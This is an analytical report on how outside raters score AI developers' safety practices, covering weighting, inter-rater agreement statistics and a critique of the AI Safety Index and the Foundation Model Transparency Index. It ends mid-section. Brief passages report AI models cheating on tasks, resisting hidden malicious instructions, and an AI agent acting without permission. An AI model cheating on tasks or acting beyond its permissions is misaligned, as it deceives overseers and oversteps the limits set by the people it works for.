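# Single scores, separate indicators and checklists in rating AI developers' safety practices

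## How a safety rating is built, and what can be compared

An AI safety rating is an outsider's published assessment of how responsibly a developer (a company that builds advanced AI models) handles the risks of its work. Nonprofits and university researchers produce most of these ratings. Seven experts grade nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the research nonprofit SaferAI, rated the written safety policies of 12 developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tabulated the contents of the same 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements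 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against promises they had made to the US government.

Several of these raters rely mostly or entirely on safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. A framework typically names the abilities the developer will test for (such as help with making biological weapons), the level at which an ability calls for stronger protection, the protections themselves, and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

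California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also supply one to the EU's AI Office. These frameworks change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework since February 2026, numbered 3.0 to 3.4, but Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2.

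### What the raters look at, and for whom

Safety ratings rely mainly on public documents. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and left out research papers and model cards (the reports developers publish about individual models), partly because large companies publish more of everything and would gain from volume alone. Wang and colleagues accepted anything a company had deliberately released about itself, but not leaks or press reports. The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including news coverage, safety benchmark results, and a 35-question survey that five of the nine developers answered.

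Test results can also be published on their own. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks of how AI models behave as autonomous agents. It rates models, and these ratings are awkward to convert into a rating of developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they processed, while another Google model had one of the highest rates of cheating on tasks, 62.8%.

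Raters who rely on disclosure have to decide how to score missing information. Wang and colleagues give a 0 when their search finds no sufficient documentation, so a company that keeps its promise without documenting it publicly gets the same score as one that breaks it. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025), which presents an index of how far affected people can influence AI development, sets out three ways to treat unknown answers. Suppose a search on ten yes/no questions finds four clear yeses, two clear noes and four unknowns. Counting the unknowns as no gives 0.40, leaving them out gives 4/6, or 0.67, and counting them as yes gives 0.80. Mushkani reports the whole range and recommends using the lowest figure for safety-critical purchasing. Raters who publish a single number have chosen one of these treatments, and that choice can affect a score more than any difference between developers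 ranked next to each other.

For Stelling and colleagues, the intended readers are regulators, investors, campaigners, and companies that build products on someone else's model. Wan and colleagues add journalists and consumers. Developers are readers too, since a rival's published practice is evidence that the practice is feasible. Some outside assessments aren't meant for the public. Under an accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026, external assessors report to a committee of the company's own board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

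### How raters judge, and how they report

Arguments about ratings often confuse two separate design choices. One is how the rater judges the evidence. A rater can give a holistic grade, weighing all the evidence on a topic without a fixed formula, as a teacher might grade an essay. Or the rater can break the topic into coded indicators, each covering a single practice or disclosure, and score each one by applying a written rule to cited evidence. If every indicator can only be met or not met, the set is a checklist.

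The rater also chooses how to report the results, and can either combine them into one composite score or publish only the separate results for each indicator or topic. Either way of judging can be used with either way of reporting.

| | Composite score | Separate results, no total |
|---|---|---|
| **Holistic grades** | Future of Life Institute | No rating in regular use |
| **Coded indicators** | Wan and colleagues | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |

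A rubric (a written description of what earns each level on a graded scale) that Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2024 comes closest to filling the empty cell. It has seven criteria, with a letter grade for each, but Stelling and colleagues list it among schemes that their creators never applied. The Future of Life Institute would fill the cell if it published its six domain grades without the overall grade.

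Separating the choices behind a rating makes it easier to tell what a complaint is about. The complaint that one number can't capture safety is about reporting, and publishing the component scores answers it. Publishing them doesn't answer the complaint that a score depends on who was on the panel, because that is about judging. Most composite ratings are published with their component scores, so in practice the dispute is often about which figure to show most prominently.

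The distinction between holistic and coded ratings is also less sharp than the table suggests. Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria, each with a list of elements to look for, but the rater then chooses among seven levels from 0% to 100%. "Partially addressed" earns 25% and "moderately addressed" earns 50%, and they concede that reasonable people could disagree about which applies. The scores are still auditable, because they give a quotation and a written reason for each of the 780 scores, so an outsider can retrace them from published evidence and rules. The Future of Life Institute also publishes its evidence, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how to weigh the evidence, so outsiders can't see how a reviewer got from the evidence to a grade.

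### Weights, and what a total can hide

A composite score is usually a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the developer's score on indicator i and wᵢ is that indicator's weight, how much it counts in the total. The weights normally add up to 1. Take two invented developers, scored from 0 to 10 on testing for dangerous abilities, on security against theft of the model, and on public disclosure.

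| | Testing | Security | Disclosure | Total, equal weights | Total, security weighted ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| Developer B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

A ranks first with equal weights, but B ranks first if security gets half the weight and testing and disclosure get a quarter each, even though nobody's conduct has changed. If testing and disclosure split the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once security's weight passes 3/8, which is an ordinary weight to choose.

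The reversal is probably a smaller problem than compensation, in which high scores on some indicators offset a low score on another. Under equal weights, A comes first with almost no protection against theft because it scores well enough on the other two indicators. Any weighted sum allows this. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for people who build national indices, points out that people choose weights to express importance, but in a sum the weights act as trade-off rates. With equal weights, one more point on disclosure makes up for one lost point on security. The handbook lists among the drawbacks of composites that they "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions".

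Real ratings can also give the same total to developers with different strengths. In the results of Stelling and colleagues, xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall. But xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA scores 14% for each and makes up the rest on governance.

The OECD calls all weights value judgements, including equal ones. When every indicator counts the same, the topics with the most indicators count the most. The list that Wan and colleagues use has twelve indicators on how a developer acquires its data and five on risks, so data acquisition affects the total more than twice as much as risks do. That may be right for an index of transparency, but someone reading it as an index of safety would accept these priorities without noticing.

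A builder can reduce compensation by multiplying scores instead of adding them. The geometric mean of A's scores is the cube root of 9 × 1 × 9, about 4.3, against 6 for B, so A falls behind B without any change in the weights. But a high enough score elsewhere can still offset a poor one. The OECD advises against both adding and multiplying when a gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another.

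A blunt alternative is to set a minimum threshold. If developers must score at least 3 on every indicator, Developer A fails whatever the weights. Mushkani recommends thresholds of this kind for safety-critical use, applied to the overall score, each of the index's four parts, and the share of indicators with any evidence. On the SaferAI figures, a threshold of 25% on each of the four dimensions would pass only OpenAI. Anthropic has a higher total (34% against 33%) but would fail because it scored 21% on risk analysis. Both would pass at 20%, and no company would pass at 30%.

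A minimum score for each indicator reveals weaknesses that a total can hide. But the choice of minimum is as open to dispute as the choice of weights, and a pass/fail result discards all detail about scores above the minimum. Using minimums to exclude developers and totals to rank the rest seems a sensible compromise. It still requires publishing the separate scores, so that readers can check which developers fell below a minimum and on which indicators.

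### Do two raters give the same score?

Everything so far takes the scores themselves for granted. Inter-rater agreement is how far independent raters give the same score to the same evidence. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they match, but some matches would happen by luck, and the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

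where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ the share to expect if each rater kept the same overall proportion of yeses but handed them out at random. Suppose two raters each code the same 40 indicators as met or not met.

| | Second rater: met | Second rater: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: met | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| First rater: not met | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

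The two raters match on 18 + 12 = 30 of 40, so pₒ = 0.75. The first rater marks 60% as met and the second 55%. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and "not met" in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so pₑ = 0.51. Kappa is then 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49, which means that 75% agreement is about halfway between the 51% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Easy checklists widen the gap between percent agreement and kappa. Suppose two raters both mark 35 of 40 items as met, the first alone marks 2 more, and the second alone marks 3. They agree on 87.5% of items, but chance would produce 88.25% agreement. Kappa is slightly below zero because nearly every item is marked "met", which gives the raters almost no opportunity to show that they can tell a pass from a fail.

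On a graded scale, a small disagreement between raters should count less than a large one, so weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They matched exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 when the penalty grew in proportion to the gap between scores and 0.73 when it grew with the square of the gap, so a kappa of 0.73 is hard to interpret without knowing which weighting was used. The disagreements clustered where a document described a practice but nothing in the files showed it in operation. Anyone who scores developers from the developers' own policies will often face this situation.

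*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends computing agreement before the raters discuss their differences, and using Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, when there are more than two raters. Stelling and colleagues reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained. That's a good way to catch mistakes, but the resulting consensus can't show how often the raters would have agreed on their own. The business-software rating in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) has no agreement figure because nobody kept the individual raters' scores.

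### Does the rating separate developers?

Raters can differ a little and still rank developers reliably, provided the developers differ a lot. Discriminating power puts the two quantities together:

D = B / (B + R/k)

B is the variance of the developers' true scores, R is the variance between raters scoring the same developer, and k is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. D runs from 0, where the differences in the published scores are all noise, to 1, where they are all real.

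Suppose a panel grades on a four-point scale and R is 0.35. Across a mixed field of strong and weak developers, B might be 0.70. D is then 0.70 / 1.05 = 0.67 with one rater and 0.70 / 0.77 = 0.91 with five. If the same five raters compare only the three leading developers, who sit close together with B = 0.10, D falls to 0.10 / 0.17 = 0.59. The panel is no worse than before, but it can tell strong developers from weak ones far better than it can order the leaders, and readers of a league table tend to look at the order of the leaders first.

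Measured values can be low. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses in a mental health setting. The reliability of a single rater (D with k = 1) was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variance reflected real differences between responses and the rest was disagreement and error. The formula gives 0.52 for three raters, and reaching 0.80 would take eleven. Experts grading companies may be more or less reliable, but expertise alone doesn't guarantee a high figure.

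The formula also assumes that differences between raters are noise that averages out, but in that study they were systematic. When one expert scored high, others systematically scored low, because they held different views of what an AI system should take on. An average of such scores may reflect a position that none of the experts holds. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) shows that people who build safety tests are divided over how to handle such disagreement. Some treat agreement as a precondition of a useful test and run long training sessions to get it, while others would rather cover the full range of views than enforce a single correct one. For a rating of developers, the second position supports publishing the spread of the panel's grades next to the average.

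Checklists can also fail to distinguish between developers, even without rater noise. If a share p of developers meets a yes/no item, the variance of that item is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half of them pass. If all pass or all fail, the variance is zero and the item can't tell any of them apart.

Many items are met by every developer assessed or by none. Of the nine elements METR looked for, three appear in all twelve frameworks: safeguards on deployed models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes/no indicators, 18 of which no developer met. Such items never change the order of developers, but they shrink the gaps between their percentage scores. For example, if one developer meets four of METR's other six elements and another meets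 one, their scores are 50 percentage points apart. If the three universal elements are counted as well, the developers meet seven and four out of nine, and the gap falls to 33 points.

Items covering practices that every developer has adopted, or that none has, don't help tell developers apart today, but they are still useful. They would show if a developer dropped a universal practice, and they identify practices missing across the industry.

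Often, too, developers' practices differ but the question is too coarse to show it. METR records accountability as present in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues rated the same twelve developers' frameworks on risk governance, a somewhat broader topic, using a graded scale, and the scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no items because narrow questions leave less to the scorer's opinion, though they acknowledge that the format is "potentially reductive". A stricter yes/no question, such as "does the framework name an executive responsible for risk?", could show some of the differences that a coarse one misses. The strictness of a checklist's questions may therefore matter more than its yes/no format.

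### Agreement and validity

A rating is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, and a rating could pass every test above without being valid. For example, two raters who count the pages of each safety framework will agree perfectly and find clear differences between developers, but they will have measured only the length of the documents. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which scores research papers against a codebook, treats agreement between coders in a trial run as evidence of "scorability", meaning that people can apply the rules consistently, but not as enough to validate the codebook.

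Experts may agree on a company's scores only because they share a general impression of it. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very similar scores across unrelated dimensions as a symptom of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a company influences every answer.

Disagreement between raters limits a score's validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A single rater's score, with a reliability of 0.269, could therefore correlate at most 0.52 with developers' real conduct, if anyone could observe it. Greater agreement raises this maximum but does not bring the actual correlation any closer to it.

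The weak point of ratings based on documents is the gap between what a company commits to and what it does. Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A developer can earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, or for promising an outside audit and then hiring a weak auditor. It can also fail to do what it wrote. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing its evaluation results, but xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card. Two careful raters reading that framework would both have marked the commitment as present, and if they also agreed on every other item, they would have had perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

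## Expert panel grades: the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the only rating in regular use that is based on holistic grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It covers five US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese ones (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and Mistral, the first European developer in the index.

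### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence, and an outside panel grades it. The staff begin by choosing indicators, 37 in this edition, which they sort into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests for dangerous abilities that a developer has actually run on its flagship model, and the part outsiders played in them
- Current harms (9): safety benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use
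- Safety frameworks (4): the content of the published framework, under headings borrowed from SaferAI
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): disclosure about models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying

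The staff emailed every developer a survey in April 2026 to fill gaps in the public documents. The longest part had 16 questions about whistleblowing, and two questions were about outside evaluators' financial or governance ties to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, and this was the first time xAI hadn't replied.

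The staff record their findings in grading sheets. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, the reason for including it, the relevant laws and a table with a column for each developer. Under biological and chemical risk, OpenAI's column lists nine evaluations of GPT-5.5 and gives the company's reasons for rating the model's abilities "High" and not "Critical", with page references to OpenAI's own report. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, since Chinese companies work under binding rules and publish fewer voluntary pledges.

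Seven reviewers received the sheets on June 3, 2026. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers give each developer a letter grade in each domain, so one who covers all six domains for all nine developers gives 54 grades. Nobody scores the 333 combinations of indicator and developer. The sheets include grading scales based on absolute standards, but each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. Reviewers also skip domains outside their expertise.

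The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. The rest is two rounds of averaging:

S = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) / 6

where each d is the mean of the grades that reviewers gave the developer in one domain. The reviewers' discretion therefore ends at the edge of the domain. Someone who thinks existential safety matters far more than information sharing can't act on that view, because each counts for a sixth. The number of graders matters too. If seven people grade a domain, each controls 1/42 of the final score, and if only four do, each controls 1/24.

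### The Summer 2026 results

The last column below is the mean of the six published letter grades, after converting each back to a number. This mean does not come from the institute.

| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Mean of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
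| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
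| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, the top three developers scored above the rest in this domain because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at these three. No developer earned an overall grade above C+.

For every developer, the mean of the letters is lower than the published score. Anthropic's letters give

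(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

but the institute reports 2.66. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), explains the gap, because it printed the average for several domains next to the letter. An average of 2.67 appears there as a C+, although it is only 0.03 short of a B-. An average of 1.68 appears as a D+, and 0.90 as a D-. So the institute rounds down: a domain gets the highest letter whose value its average reaches. It then calculates the overall score from the unrounded averages.

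Each letter therefore marks the lowest score in a range. Anthropic's C+ in risk assessment could mean any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and its six letters together allow any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Its published score of 2.66 is within that range, and the other eight scores are also within the ranges their letters allow. The only exception that I know of in the earlier editions is DeepSeek's July 2025 score of 0.37, which is below the 0.38 minimum for its letters. A different rounding in one domain would explain it.

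Rounding down also means that a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C. The institute's table marks the change with a downward arrow, but the text of the same report still gives OpenAI a C+.

### How small a difference means anything?

Z.ai ranks fifth with a score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Their letter grades match in five of the six domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better grade in the other, governance. Alibaba Cloud would therefore rank higher by the published letters alone, and Z.ai is ahead only because the scores include fractions that the letters leave out.

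One grade from one reviewer could reverse the order of the two companies. Suppose seven people graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D- instead of an F. Its domain average would rise by 0.7/7 = 0.1, and its overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.017. That is more than the gap between the companies, so it is sensible to treat them as tied.

Whether larger gaps are meaningful depends on how much reviewers differ, which the institute doesn't report. If the grades for one developer in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.7 (about two steps, such as C to B-), and seven people grade everything independently, then each overall score has a standard error of roughly 0.11, and the difference between two scores has one of roughly 0.15. Gaps below 0.3 would then be doubtful. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) and Google DeepMind's over Meta (0.69) would be above that threshold.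 OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) would be just under it. Every gap between neighbours in the ranking from Z.ai downwards would also be too small, though Z.ai would still be clearly ahead of Mistral.

The true figure could be better or worse than this. A reviewer who is harsh with every company doesn't change the ranking. But a halo effect would affect the grades in all six domains, so averaging them wouldn't remove it.

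### What an outsider can check

The index publishes its evidence, which makes it easier to check than ratings that publish only results. Readers can follow the links in the grading sheets, look up the cited pages, and point out any documents the staff missed. The developers' survey answers are in an appendix.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) says that individual grades are kept confidential to get candid assessments. That's a fair concern when academics grade companies that may fund research in their field. But the institute also keeps confidential how many people graded each domain in 2026, how much their grades varied, and what weights each had in mind. The 2026 results also omit the domain averages. The three leading companies all have a C+ in risk assessment, so readers can't check the institute's claim that OpenAI leads in that domain.

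Readers can infer a little about reviewers' agreement from the arithmetic. The lowest grade above an F is worth 0.7, so a domain average between 0 and 0.7 means that some reviewers gave an F and others gave something better. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. The average behind a D- is below 1.0, so if the five Fs had been unanimous, Mistral's overall score would be below 0.17. Its published score is 0.33, so reviewers must have disagreed in at least one domain where the table shows an F.

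In 2024, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), xAI and Meta had published no safety framework, and each averaged 0.35 in that domain. With seven graders or fewer, 0.35 is possible only if half gave a D- and half an F. The panel was evenly divided over how to grade a missing framework, even though the Future of Life Institute had supplied a rough rubric. Reviewers split in a similar way in 2026 over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there either. A coding rule would have treated missing evidence the same way for every developer, though not necessarily the right way.

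The institute could publish the lowest and highest grade in each domain, along with the number of graders, without exposing individual reviewers. This would help readers judge the gaps between developers. With a full list of anonymous grades, readers might guess which of the seven named reviewers gave each one, because the reviewers' opinions are known, but they would be unlikely to manage this from a range.

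### The case for discretion

The best argument for holistic grades is that a developer can have the right document and still behave badly. Meta is the clearest case in the 2026 edition. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably on quality, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Meta would have met a checklist item that required only the existence of a policy. A checklist could also include an item on non-disparagement agreements, but someone would have to think of it before the case came up.

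Judgement also helps in grading commitments that are too weak to bind a developer. xAI has published a framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities. Reviewers observed that it has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision and does not define who makes that decision. They gave the framework a D, one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without a framework.

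How well a company handles incidents is also hard to count. Reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for dealing properly with an AI agent that had acted without permission. In a simple tally, the incident would have counted against the company however it responded.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A panel can compare a developer with its own past promises without any special indicator. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Perhaps most reviewers thought that the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review outweighed the retreat,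 or perhaps only one or two minded the retreat much. Both positions are defensible, but a reader would draw very different conclusions about Anthropic from each, and can't know which explanation is right because the reviewers' grades are confidential.

So discretion lets reviewers take a broken promise into account, but readers can't be sure that they did. I think discretion is useful mainly when reviewers' reasons are published with the grade. The institute publishes short extracts from their comments, which help, but it chooses the extracts and doesn't say who gave which grade.

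Safety culture is also often given as a reason to use expert judgement, since it is difficult to record on a form. The index captures it less well than one might hope. The institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue culture, and reviewers see mostly what the staff put in the sheets.

### The limitations the institute admits, and its role as a campaigner

The institute acknowledges several weaknesses in the index. Companies control what they disclose, so it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute's staff can't verify company claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They can't assess how much companies spend on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. The benchmarks used to grade current harms miss much of the real-world damage, such as psychological harm to users. Letting experts weigh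 indicators as they see fit can also conflict with keeping grades consistent.

The Future of Life Institute says less about its own position. It describes the index's purpose as creating "reputational pressure", and it also campaigns for laws that would bind the companies it rates. The website that carries the press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), also announces a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios' report on the 2026 results, notes that several panel members share the institute's serious concern about advanced AI.

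A shared outlook of this kind probably affects how high the grades are more than how the companies rank, since a strict panel is strict with all nine. If every reviewer thinks that no company should be building superintelligence without a plan to control it, they will all give low marks for existential safety, which would partly explain why no company scored above a C+. Even if the institute published evidence of close agreement among these reviewers, that would not show that experts with other views would agree.

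The choice of indicators leaves the ranking somewhat open to criticism. One of the ten indicators under information sharing is whether a developer answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the institute recruited signatories for that statement. A third indicator covers the developer's stance on AI safety laws. All three arguably bear on safety, but the first two also reward cooperation with the institute or agreement with it.

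The effect on scores looks modest. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from F to A on both the survey and the statement would add 0.8 to the domain grade and 0.13 to the overall score. Only one gap between neighbours in the 2026 table is smaller than that, the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Still, the index would lose very little by dropping the statement as an indicator, and doing so would remove an easy objection.

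Mistral objected on different grounds, telling Axios that the approach penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them add their own safety controls. The objection is somewhat valid for current harms, where one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards through further training. It does little to explain the Fs elsewhere, because a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

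### Have the developers changed, or has the index?

The institute presents the index as a way to follow developers over time. The scores so far, with the numbers of indicators and reviewers behind them, are:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
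| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The change in scores between the first two editions is the least reliable. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51, and at least 0.33 of that came from one domain, where its grade went from D+ to A-. In 2024 this domain, then called transparency and communication, included lobbying and testimony to policymakers, and developers that ignored the survey lost a grade step. By July 2025 it was called information sharing, lobbying had moved to governance, and new indicators covered system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) and published descriptions of how the model should behave. The two grades therefore measure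 different things, though Anthropic may well have become more open in those seven months.

Lobbying moved again before the next edition, from governance back to information sharing. Anthropic's governance grade then fell from A- to B-, even though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) praised the company for improving its governance. OpenAI's rose from C- to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D to C-. The move probably explains part of these changes. Anthropic had been friendlier to AI regulation than its US rivals, so no longer counting lobbying under governance would have tended to lower its grade and raise theirs. Google DeepMind had also disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy, which would have helped its grade anyway.

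OpenAI's grade for current harms dropped from B to C- in the same edition. Cumming attributed much of the general fall in that domain to recent incidents involving ChatGPT. None of the domain's seven indicators at the time covered incidents, so the reviewers apparently counted them on their own initiative. The institute added an indicator for incidents in 2026. Defenders of reviewer discretion would approve of this, since the panel responded to serious harm before the indicators covered it. But the staff had also removed two tests of resistance to attack from the domain and added a different set of benchmarks, and readers can't tell from the published grades how much of the fall was due to the incidents and how much to these changes.

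The December 2025 and July 2026 editions are the most comparable. The staff kept all 35 indicators and added two, on incidents and military use. Military use had also been in the first edition, but not in the two 2025 editions. Six reviewers stayed, two left and one joined. If every reviewer graded every domain, this turnover could explain Google DeepMind's fall of 0.07 without anyone changing their opinion. The two who left would only have had to grade the company about 0.3 higher than the others did, which is one grade step. The changes for Anthropic and OpenAI are even smaller, so all three are best read as no change.

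xAI's fall of 0.52 is another matter. For turnover alone to produce it, the two who left would have had to give xAI an average of at least 2.4, a C+, while the six who stayed averaged no more than 0.76. That is hard to believe, so the remaining reviewers almost certainly lowered their grades. Whether xAI's conduct got worse is less clear. Most of the drop came in governance and information sharing, and xAI had just stopped answering a survey that asks mainly about the first and counts as an indicator in the second. Meta went the other way, answering after being the only US developer to decline in December, and rose from sixth to fourth. It had also published a much fuller safety report on its new model, so some of the improvement is probably real. The change in rank exaggerates it, though, because only 0.07 had separated fourth place from sixth.

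DeepSeek's grades are the most puzzling. Its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 to 0.47 within a year, and its risk assessment grade went from F to D to F. In both 2025 editions the institute urged DeepSeek to publish basic safety evaluations, and in 2026 it still found little or nothing to assess. New reviewers can't account for the rise, since all six from July 2025 were still on the panel in December, and the two newcomers would have had to give DeepSeek nearly a B to raise the average that much by themselves. The notes on Chinese regulation may have made reviewers more lenient in December, but reviewers had the notes again in July 2026, when the score fell. The panel seems to have relaxed its standard for a company with little evidence in December and then tightened it again.

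The institute could test for that by mixing a few of the previous edition's grading sheets in with the new ones, with company names removed where possible. Any difference between the old and new grades for those sheets would come from the panel, not the developers.

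## One hundred yes-or-no indicators: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A panel's standards can drift unintentionally between editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index guards against this by putting its standards in writing. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT started it in October 2023 to measure how much companies reveal about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer and its leading model, and the score is the number of yes answers.

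The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer gets a point for telling the public how it handles a risk, even if it handles the risk badly. Disclosure matters because regulators, researchers and customers can't respond to practices they don't know about. Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring it by pointing to social media, where companies disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared data, and the public learned about the harm too late.

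In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, computing power, money), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Only some concern safety, most directly the five on risks, the five on mitigations (the safeguards a developer builds in) and the seven on monitoring after release.

### From a question to a point

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what earns the point, and an example answer that would earn it. Seven companies wrote their own reports answering the 2025 questions, and the index team wrote reports for the other six from the companies' public documents. Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of indicator and company, discussed any differences until they agreed, and wrote down their reasons. Every company received its draft scores and could object or supply more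 information.

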